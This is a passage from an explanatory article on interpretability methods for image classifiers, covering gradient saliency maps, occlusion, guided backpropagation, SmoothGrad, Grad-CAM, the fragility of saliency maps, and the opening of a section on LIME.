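# Saliency maps, feature visualisation, LIME and SHAP: what they can and cannot show about a classifier

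## Background: image classifiers and the attempt to explain them after training

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a number to each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Since 2012 the program has usually been a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Nobody can read those numbers and tell what the network detects. Between about 2014 and 2019, researchers mainly used a few methods to try to find out. Saliency maps are heatmaps over an input that mark the parts said to matter for a given output. LIME and SHAP also explain one prediction at a time, by giving a weight to each part of the input. Feature visualisation uses optimisation to make an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network.

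### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network turns that grid into a score for each category by passing it through a series of layers. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, from the notes for Stanford's CS231n course, works through a small example with photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and ten categories.

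The first layer consists of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 colours deep, which makes 75 weights, plus one constant, the bias. At each position in the photograph the network multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products and the bias. It then sets the result to zero if it is negative. For filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of image $x$, the output is

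$$a_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{u,v,c} w_k(u,v,c)\, x(i+u,\, j+v,\, c)\Big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ run over the filter's width and height and $c$ over the colours. The outputs at all positions form a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the photograph matches the filter's pattern. Twelve filters give twelve channels. A pooling step then shrinks each channel from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16, which leaves 3,072 numbers. In the last layer each of the ten categories has its own weight for each of those 3,072 numbers, and the weighted sum is the category's class score.

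Larger networks stack many such layers, and each later layer's filters run over the channels of the layer before it. First-layer filters tend to respond to edges and blotches of colour, while later ones can respond to whole patterns, such as the honeycombs and wheels CS231n gives as examples. A "unit" is either a single neuron (one entry in one of these grids) or a whole channel, since the activation of both can be measured.

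The network usually turns its scores into probabilities in its last step, with the softmax formula $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Work on explanation often uses the score $S_c$ instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because the probability of "dog" can go up merely because the score for "cat" went down.

### Training, ImageNet and the gradient

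The weights come from training on labelled photographs. The training program runs a photograph through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network assigns the correct category a low probability. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for every photograph in the collection, many times over.

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a database of photographs arranged by noun. It held 14,197,122 photographs by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 categories. They took the photographs from Flickr and other search engines, had people label them by hand, and withheld the labels of the test photographs. "Trained on ImageNet" usually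 means trained on the 2012 version of this subset, according to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). They count 118 dog breeds among the categories, which may be why so many published heatmaps show dogs.

AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, turned the field towards this approach. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters (weights and biases). On the 2010 test photographs, its highest-scoring category was wrong 39.7% of the time, and the correct category was missing from its top five 18.9% of the time. Later networks make far fewer errors, but the convolutional networks that researchers still train in 2026 work on the same principle.

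One more quantity is needed, because many of the explanation methods rest on it. The gradient of a class score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each pixel value changes, $g_i = \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. If $g_i$ is 0.3 for some pixel value, then raising that value by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.03. For a small change $\delta$ to the whole image,

$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i g_i\, \delta_i$$

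The approximation gets worse as the change gets bigger, because the score is a highly non-linear function of the image. Finding the gradient takes little computation. Training already uses backpropagation to find how the loss changes with every weight in one backward pass through the network. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (2021) describes a small modification that holds the weights fixed and differentiates the class score with respect to the pixels instead. For AlexNet, whose input is 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, a single backward pass gives all 154,587 rates of change.

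### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers judge a classifier on test photographs that played no part in training. High accuracy there is real evidence that the network's rule, whatever it is, gives correct answers on photographs of the same kind. It is weak evidence about what the rule is. Here is an invented case:

Suppose every mug in a collection of photographs stands on a wooden table and every bowl on a white cloth. A network that detects wood grain but not handles would label every test photograph from this collection correctly.

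Wood grain is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. A single photograph of a mug on a cloth might expose the problem, but more test photographs from the same collection would not, because they would contain the same coincidence.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a similar case. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance level when the positions changed. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position and the number of white pixels), and no test on pictures with that layout could have distinguished between these rules. The example is contrived, and a convolutional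 network would have avoided this failure by design. The paper also describes a real pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

The newest evidence concerns cues that people cannot see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each category. They varied how often a photograph got its category's setting instead of a random one, and trained ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, on each version. When the link between category and setting was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs recompressed in the same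 way as the training ones, so higher test accuracy accompanied heavier reliance on a cue unrelated to the object.

In the unaltered 1,000-category ImageNet set, the association between category and JPEG setting is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Stojnić and colleagues found that weak planted links did not noticeably reduce accuracy. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on compression traces. Still, the network trained on the unaltered photographs encoded the JPEG setting more strongly than one trained with the association removed, so it learned some of the cue even though no one had planted it.

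Accuracy figures don't show what a network relies on, and that question can stay open for years even for much-studied networks. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues wrote that image classifiers depend strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour cues under controlled conditions and found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape.

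### Three questions about a trained network

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, object to the term "black box" because anyone with the model can look up every parameter, and the mathematics of each step is well understood. The difficulty is in linking millions of numbers to concepts that people use. Rudner and Toner contrast this with a linear model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling, where each of the two main parameters belongs to one named quantity and a reader can compare them.

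People who ask for an explanation of a network may want different things. With the mug classifier, someone might ask which parts of one photograph mattered for its "mug" score, and the true answer would be the table. Someone else might ask what a given unit responds to, and learn that it is active wherever there are thin parallel brown lines. A third person might ask how the network computes its answer. A reply would have to say, for example, that the brown-line unit raises the "mug" score, that another unit, active on white fabric, lowers it, and that nothing sensitive to handles affects either score.

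Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are meant to show which parts of an input mattered, and feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit responds to. None of them is meant to recover the computation. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make nearly the same distinctions. They compare methods that score input features to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct by stimulus and response without reference to anything in between. They also distinguish studying what a network represents from studying what operations it performs. They consider the approaches complementary, which seems right as long as nobody presents an answer to one question as an answer to another.

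A heatmap that highlights a table does not show whether the network responded to wood grain, the colour brown or the table's edge. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights a sandwich does not show whether a sandwich classifier detects sandwiches. The regions that matter for a score can also differ from those that activate a given unit. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) notes that the two seem unrelated in early figures by Zeiler and Fergus (2014), which show both for the same photographs.

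Methods in both groups are often called "correlational", meaning that they relate inputs to scores or activations without testing the computation between them. The label is open to dispute, since covering part of a photograph to see how the network responds is a kind of experiment, though it changes only the input and not the network's interior.

### Post hoc, local, global, faithful

Saliency maps, feature visualisation, LIME and SHAP are all post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training by a method separate from the model. The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, traces that approach to the 1980s, to decision trees and to models that add up one simple curve per variable. It works best when the inputs are things like age or income, and is less suited to images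 because a single pixel means very little. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which offers whatever else can be learned from the model and may be useful even if it doesn't show how the model works.

An explanation can also be local or global. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application, and global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general. Saliency maps are local. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* also classes LIME and SHAP as local, but notes that SHAP values from many inputs can be combined into a global summary. Feature visualisation is harder to categorise. Its images are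 global in the sense that they do not depend on any particular photograph, but they do not describe a network's average behaviour over a dataset.

The most important distinction for judging these methods is between faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks. In the mug case, a faithful heatmap would cover the table and look like a mistake, while most viewers would probably prefer an unfaithful one that traced the handle.

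Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people should not judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argued that explanations should not be scored against human annotations, which record what a model ought to use rather than what it does use. Even a measurable benefit to users does not establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would not show what the model had used.

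They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, though researchers still have no direct way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the same distinction and describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

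### The main works, 2009 to 2019

This line of work begins in 2009 with a technical report by Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent on visualising the units of deep networks. Baehrens and colleagues published a paper on explaining individual classifications in 2010. Zeiler and Fergus circulated their study of convolutional networks in 2013 and published it in 2014. Simonyan and colleagues also released theirs in 2013, and Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in 2014. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, and Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, both date from 2016. The busiest year was 2017, with integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues), SHAP (Lundberg and Lee), DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues), SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues) and, in November, *Feature Visualization* by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks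 for Saliency Maps* in 2018. In May 2019 Rudin published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which calls for models that people can interpret directly.

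## Saliency maps that measure how a score responds to changes in the image

You can find out which parts of a photograph matter for a class score by changing the photograph and measuring how the score responds. Two methods from late 2013 do this. Occlusion covers one part of the photograph at a time and runs the network again on each altered copy. The gradient map uses calculus to estimate, for every pixel at once, how a very small change to that pixel would affect the score. Guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM came later and aim for maps that are cleaner or more specific to one class, but each also changes what a bright pixel means.

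### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues started from a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the class score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values,

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

where $I$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a large effect on the score, so the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular photograph $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one, with the gradient $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$, taken at $I_0$, in place of the weights. Unlike the weights of a linear model, the gradient differs from one photograph to the next.

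Each pixel has three gradient values, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{q \in \{\text{red, green, blue}\}} |w_{ijq}|$$

A pixel with gradients of 0.1 for red, −0.4 for green and 0.2 for blue therefore gets the value 0.4. The map does not record that the 0.4 came from green, or that more green would have lowered the score.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gave a reason for dropping the gradient's sign. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, though both are balls. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, while signed values can be more useful for handwritten digits, which are always white. They also recommended capping the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few pixels with very large gradients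 can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black. The look of a gradient map therefore depends partly on display choices unrelated to the network.

Simonyan and colleagues described the bright pixels in a saliency map as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected them to lie on the object. The description follows from the definition of a gradient, but the expectation is an empirical guess. They tested it in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where entrants had to draw a box around the object. Their program took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as samples of the background's. A standard colour-segmentation algorithm then used these samples to separate the object from the background. The method had five guesses per photograph, and all five were wrong for 46.4% of the test photographs. The winner,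 which had trained on human-drawn boxes, failed on 29.9%.

So the bright pixels lie on the object often enough to help locate it. This is weaker evidence that the map explains the classification than it may seem, because a map can do well in a localisation contest by covering the object, whether or not the network relies on the object. A faithful map of the mug classifier that detects wood grain would do badly.

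### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier really responds to the object or just to its surroundings. They ran the network on a photograph, placed a grey square over one part of it, ran the network again, and recorded the probability of the correct class. They then moved the square and repeated this until it had covered every part of the photograph. Plotting the recorded probability at each position of the square gives a map in which low values mark the places that matter. Other versions plot the drop,

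$$O(i,j) = S_c(x) - S_c\big(x^{(i,j)}\big)$$

where $x^{(i,j)}$ is the photograph with the square at position $(i,j)$, so that high values mark those places instead.

Zeiler and Fergus showed three photographs. In one, a Pomeranian has a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, even though the most active channel in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car. In the last photograph, the most active channel in that layer responded to faces, while the label "Afghan hound" depended on the dog. They concluded that the model locates objects within the scene. That is fair for these photographs, but the same network can respond to the background in many others.

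Occlusion has an advantage over the gradient map because it measures the network's actual response to an altered photograph instead of approximating it. It also needs no access to the weights. However, it is slow, and Bau estimates that a single photograph takes hundreds of runs. He also notes that the choice of mask is arbitrary. The square could be a circle or a blur, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills it with random pixels instead of grey. The choice of fill can change the map a great deal.

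### An example with nine pixels

Take a black-and-white image of 3 by 3 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a "network" that consists of one weighted sum followed by a ReLU (the step that sets negative values to zero):

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}x_{ij} - 1\Big)$$

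The weighted sum is 0.5 + 2 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.8, so the score is 1.8. Because the sum is above the threshold, the gradient is simply $w$, and the gradient map contains its absolute values. For the occlusion maps, cover one pixel at a time, first with black (0) and then with mid-grey (0.5), and write down how far the score drops:

$$\text{gradient} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{black cover} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.8 & -0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{grey cover} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

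The brightest pixel in the gradient map is the top-left corner, which is black in the image and adds nothing to the score. It is bright because raising it by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.4, more than the same change anywhere else. Covering it with black therefore changes nothing, while covering it with grey raises the score by 2. The centre pixel contributes most to the score, and covering it causes the largest drop in both occlusion maps. With the black cover, the drop is 1.8 instead of the 2 expected from its weight, because the score cannot fall below zero. Covering the pixels above and below the centre with black changes the score, but covering them with grey has no effect because they are already grey.

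All three maps are correct. They answer different questions, and none of the answers is "the" importance of a pixel.

If the formula subtracts 3 instead of 1, the sum falls below the threshold, the score is 0, and both the gradient map and the black-cover map are zero everywhere. Yet raising the corner pixel by 0.1 would lift the score to 0.2. A dark map therefore does not prove that the pixels are irrelevant, because the score may only be locally flat. Saturation, a related problem in which a feature has already pushed the score onto a plateau, motivated integrated gradients.

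### What a bright pixel means

A bright pixel in a gradient map means that a small change to one of that pixel's colour values in this particular photograph would move the chosen class score, up or down, more than the same change to a pixel that is darker in the map. The pixel's current value may have contributed nothing to the score, as with the corner pixel above.

People often read more into a bright pixel than the score's sensitivity to it. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives the correct definition but then describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at". A bright patch on a dog's face does not show that the network recognised the face, though someone who reads that phrase will probably conclude that it did. The patch would be equally bright if the network responded to the texture of the fur or to the contrast between the eyes and the coat. A network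 that used the dog's face as evidence *against* "cat" could also produce a bright patch there in the map for "cat".

Occlusion instead shows how much the score would change if a particular fill replaced a region of the image. Because this is a large change, the result is closer to what people usually want to know, but it doesn't show which property of the region had the effect.

### Guided backpropagation

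Zeiler and Fergus had also introduced the "deconvnet", which runs a unit's activation backwards through the network to produce an image of the pattern that excited it. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as computing a gradient, and that the two procedures differ only at the ReLU steps. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, needed a new version because they had built a network without max-pooling layers, and the deconvnet relies on a record of which value won in each pooling region. They combined the two rules. Let $f$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back. Then the signal that continues backwards is

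- $R$ if $f > 0$, and otherwise 0, for the ordinary gradient;
- $R$ if $R > 0$, and otherwise 0, for the deconvnet;
- $R$ if both $f > 0$ and $R > 0$, and otherwise 0, for guided backpropagation.

The extra condition removes the paths through neurons that lower the activation under study. The pictures become much sharper, with crisp eyes, ears and whiskers, but they no longer measure sensitivity. Springenberg and colleagues noted that the method does not compute a true gradient. Suppose that two neurons receive the same positive value $x$, and the score is the first neuron's output minus the second's. Changing $x$ slightly has no effect on the score, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation discards the negative path and returns 1, so a pixel can appear bright even though changing it slightly would not change the score.

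Later work found that guided backpropagation gains sharpness but loses information about the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) took photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories, made a map for each category, and asked 43 online workers which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53.33% of the time with the less attractive deconvnet maps. Smilkov and colleagues also judged guided backpropagation the weakest of the methods they compared at separating two objects in one photograph, and found that it tends to fail on photographs with a uniform background.

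### SmoothGrad and the noise in gradient maps

In plain gradient maps, some bright pixels fall on the object and others seem to be scattered at random. Smilkov and colleagues considered several explanations for this speckle. The network might really depend on the scattered pixels, or the gradient might be a poor measure of importance. They conjectured that the gradient fluctuates rapidly between nearly identical images, so its value at any one image is partly accidental.

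To test this, they added a tiny amount of random noise to one photograph and tracked the gradient at a single pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The versions looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the line correctly, but the pixel's gradients for red, green and blue changed substantially. This is good evidence that such fluctuations occur, but one pixel is not enough to show how much of the speckle they cause.

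The remedy is to average the map over many noisy copies of the photograph:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. On 200 random photographs, they judged the averaged maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged by eye because there was no ground truth to compare with, and they acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

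A SmoothGrad map shows the score's average sensitivity over noisy copies of the image, which can be more useful than the gradient at the original image alone but is a different quantity. Some of the noisy copies have pixel values that no real image could have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in the map to these copies, and estimates the proportion at up to about 12.6%.

Some of the speckle comes from the network rather than the method. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks which better resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to cause a wrong label) have clearer gradient maps that show structures from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues had already seen something similar when they trained a network on noisy images. If changing the network makes the map clearer, the original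 network's messy map may have been accurate.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping avoids single pixels altogether. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks in which only two simple steps follow the last convolutional layer. The network sums each channel over all positions, and each class score is a weighted sum of the results. If $a_k(p)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for class $c$, then swapping the order of the two sums gives

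$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\sum_p a_k(p)\Big) = \sum_p M_c(p), \qquad \text{where} \quad M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c\, a_k(p)$$

The map $M_c$ divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last layer. A high value at a position means that the activations there add a lot to the score, not that the score is sensitive to changes in them. This division is exact only at that layer. Each position depends on a large region of the photograph, so stretching the 14 by 14 grid over the photograph only roughly indicates which pixels were responsible.

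The maps vary with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. Zhou and colleagues' method was also better than plain gradients at drawing boxes around objects, with a five-guess error of 43.0% against 50.55% for gradients on the same family of network. But the method requires a particular architecture, so for most networks they had to remove layers and retrain, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy fell much more, and they had to add two convolutional layers to recover most of the loss.

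Selvaraju and colleagues removed that requirement in 2016. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, replaces the weights $w_k^c$, which most networks do not have, with averaged gradients. For a chosen convolutional layer with channels $A^k$ and $Z$ positions per channel, the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$ is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

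and the map is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The weight measures how much the score would rise, on average, if the channel became slightly more active. The weighted sum is high wherever channels with large positive weights are active. The final ReLU removes negative values, which Selvaraju and colleagues thought were likely to belong to other categories. For the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, the gradient equals $w_k^c$ at every position, so averaging has no effect and Grad-CAM produces the same map as class activation mapping, except for the ReLU. This equality does not hold in other networks, and Bau observes that the main justification for averaging the gradients is that it works well in practice.

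To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the blurry Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation picture. In the experiment with the 43 workers, the combination raised the share of correct answers from 44.44% to 61.23%. To check faithfulness, the researchers compared both methods' maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and Grad-CAM and occlusion often disagree about which regions matter more.

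The Grad-CAM paper's most persuasive example is a classifier of doctors and nurses, trained on pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% on a different test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers counted the men and women in the training pictures. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps led the researchers to suspect that the network was using gender, but could not have shown this without the count and the retraining.

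In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability of about $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, which means the "tiger cat" score was about 37 below the "airliner" score. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, but it also shows that a bright region does not mean the network has recognised the object there. The map depends on the channel activations and the gradients of the "tiger cat" score, neither of which has to reflect whether that score is close to the highest.

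Researchers have proposed many variants. Grad-CAM++ computes the weights from positive gradients only. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It applies each channel as a mask on the photograph and weights the channel by the score that the masked photograph gets. Ablation-CAM switches channels off and measures how the score changes. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) merges gradient-based and region-based maps and treats their agreement as a sign of reliability. This agreement is only modest evidence, because both maps may share the same flaw.

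### Tiny changes to the photograph can change the map

If the gradient fluctuates between images that look the same, the map does too. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) measured this change in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly and shifted every pixel value up or down at random by 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The label stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still among the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients and of two methods that divide the score among pixels, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

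Deliberate changes altered the map more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the alteration, within the same limit of 8, that would change the map most without changing the label. One such alteration to a photograph of a trailer truck moved the brightest area of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made barely visible changes to images that turned the map into a picture of their choice while the network's output stayed about the same. In one case the map displayed the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

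The cause lies in how quickly the gradient changes from point to point. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. A linear score has no curvature, so its map never changes. In the nine-pixel example the map stays constant until the weighted sum drops to the threshold, and there every value in it falls to zero at once. A deep network has a great many thresholds of this kind, and an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each of them can add up to a large effect.

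Ghorbani and colleagues noted that random changes to the image altered the individual top pixels but left the overall shape of the maps much the same, so these changes matter less to someone who reads only the broad outline. They also argued that the network is fragile rather than the method, because each map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own image. That seems right, but it means that a gradient map applies to one exact grid of numbers, while its readers generally want to know about the photograph as they see it, which includes all the grids that look the same.

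Adversarial training can reduce this fragility. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that it made gradient maps considerably more stable on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with little effect on accuracy. However, MNIST is a very easy dataset, and adversarial training produces a new network, so it does not help someone who has to explain an existing one.

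A saliency map can also depend on how a program encodes the image. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the biases in the first layer. If $m$ is the constant added to every image, setting $b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$ cancels it, so the two networks give identical outputs for corresponding images. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation also gave identical maps. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, a common way to sharpen a map, gave different maps for the two networks because the constant carries over into the product. SmoothGrad's maps matched only when those of the method it was averaging did. Smilkov and colleagues had warned of a related defect in such products. If black is coded as 0, the product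 is zero at every black pixel, so the map can't highlight a black ball however much the network depends on it.

### Maps for two labels on the same photograph

A map that explains a network's "daisy" label should differ from the map for "ant", at least when the network has different evidence for the two. The early papers showed such differences in selected photographs, often ones with two separate objects. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested for them systematically in five methods from the Grad-CAM family, using four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. For each network they sampled 1,000 validation photographs and kept those that it classified correctly. For each remaining photograph, they made one map for the network's top label and another for its second-ranked label, then calculated what share of the most salient 5% of pixels the two maps had in common.

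The criterion was lenient. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%, though two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%. The table gives the p-values from a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, where a value below 0.05 is a pass.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
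| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. Failing does not prove that the two maps were identical, but a p-value of 1 on a one-sided test indicates that the overlaps mostly lay above 50%. Even the DenseNet result depended on the layer used to compute the maps, and few people who look at a heatmap know which layer it came from. When Williamson and colleagues used the network's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolution, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM all failed, and only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

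The overlap test cannot show whether the methods or the networks cause the overlap. A network's top two labels are often similar, such as two kinds of lizard, and both scores may depend on the same patch of skin. An earlier version of *CASE* shows almost identical Grad-CAM maps for less similar pairs, including "daisy" and "ant", "clog" and "doormat", and "electric guitar" and "stage". These look more like failures of the method, but a network that has learned to associate ants with flowers could use the flower as evidence for both labels. Either way, a Grad-CAM map for the top label often fails to show why that label scored higher than the second.

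CASE, Williamson and colleagues' method, takes the gradient for the target class and subtracts the part it shares with the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It passed on all four networks, as expected of a method designed to remove what the maps have in common. Its maps were no better overall at identifying influential pixels. Removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much with CASE as with Grad-CAM on every network, and LayerCAM and Score-CAM caused significantly larger falls on VGG.

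Methods that alter the photograph can also produce different maps for different labels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method derived from occlusion that searches for the smallest set of pixels needed to preserve the probability of a chosen class when the rest are blurred. On a photograph of a dessert, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44, and the search picked out visibly different regions for the two labels. This is only one photograph, and the ice cream and sauce occupy different parts of it.

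## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

Occlusion covers one patch of a photograph at a time, so it can miss a cue that appears twice, because the uncovered copy may keep the score high. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from which regions are visible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. The formula is called a surrogate model because it imitates a complex model near a single input, and its weights are the explanation. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on both random forests and neural networks.

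### The algorithm

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the image version runs with its default settings:

1. A segmentation algorithm called quickshift divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. It produced about 60 per photograph in their experiments.
2. The program makes 1,000 altered copies of the photograph. In each copy, every superpixel has an even chance of disappearing under a flat fill of its own average colour. (Ribeiro and colleagues greyed it out.)
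3. The classifier runs on every copy, and the program records the probability of the class in question.
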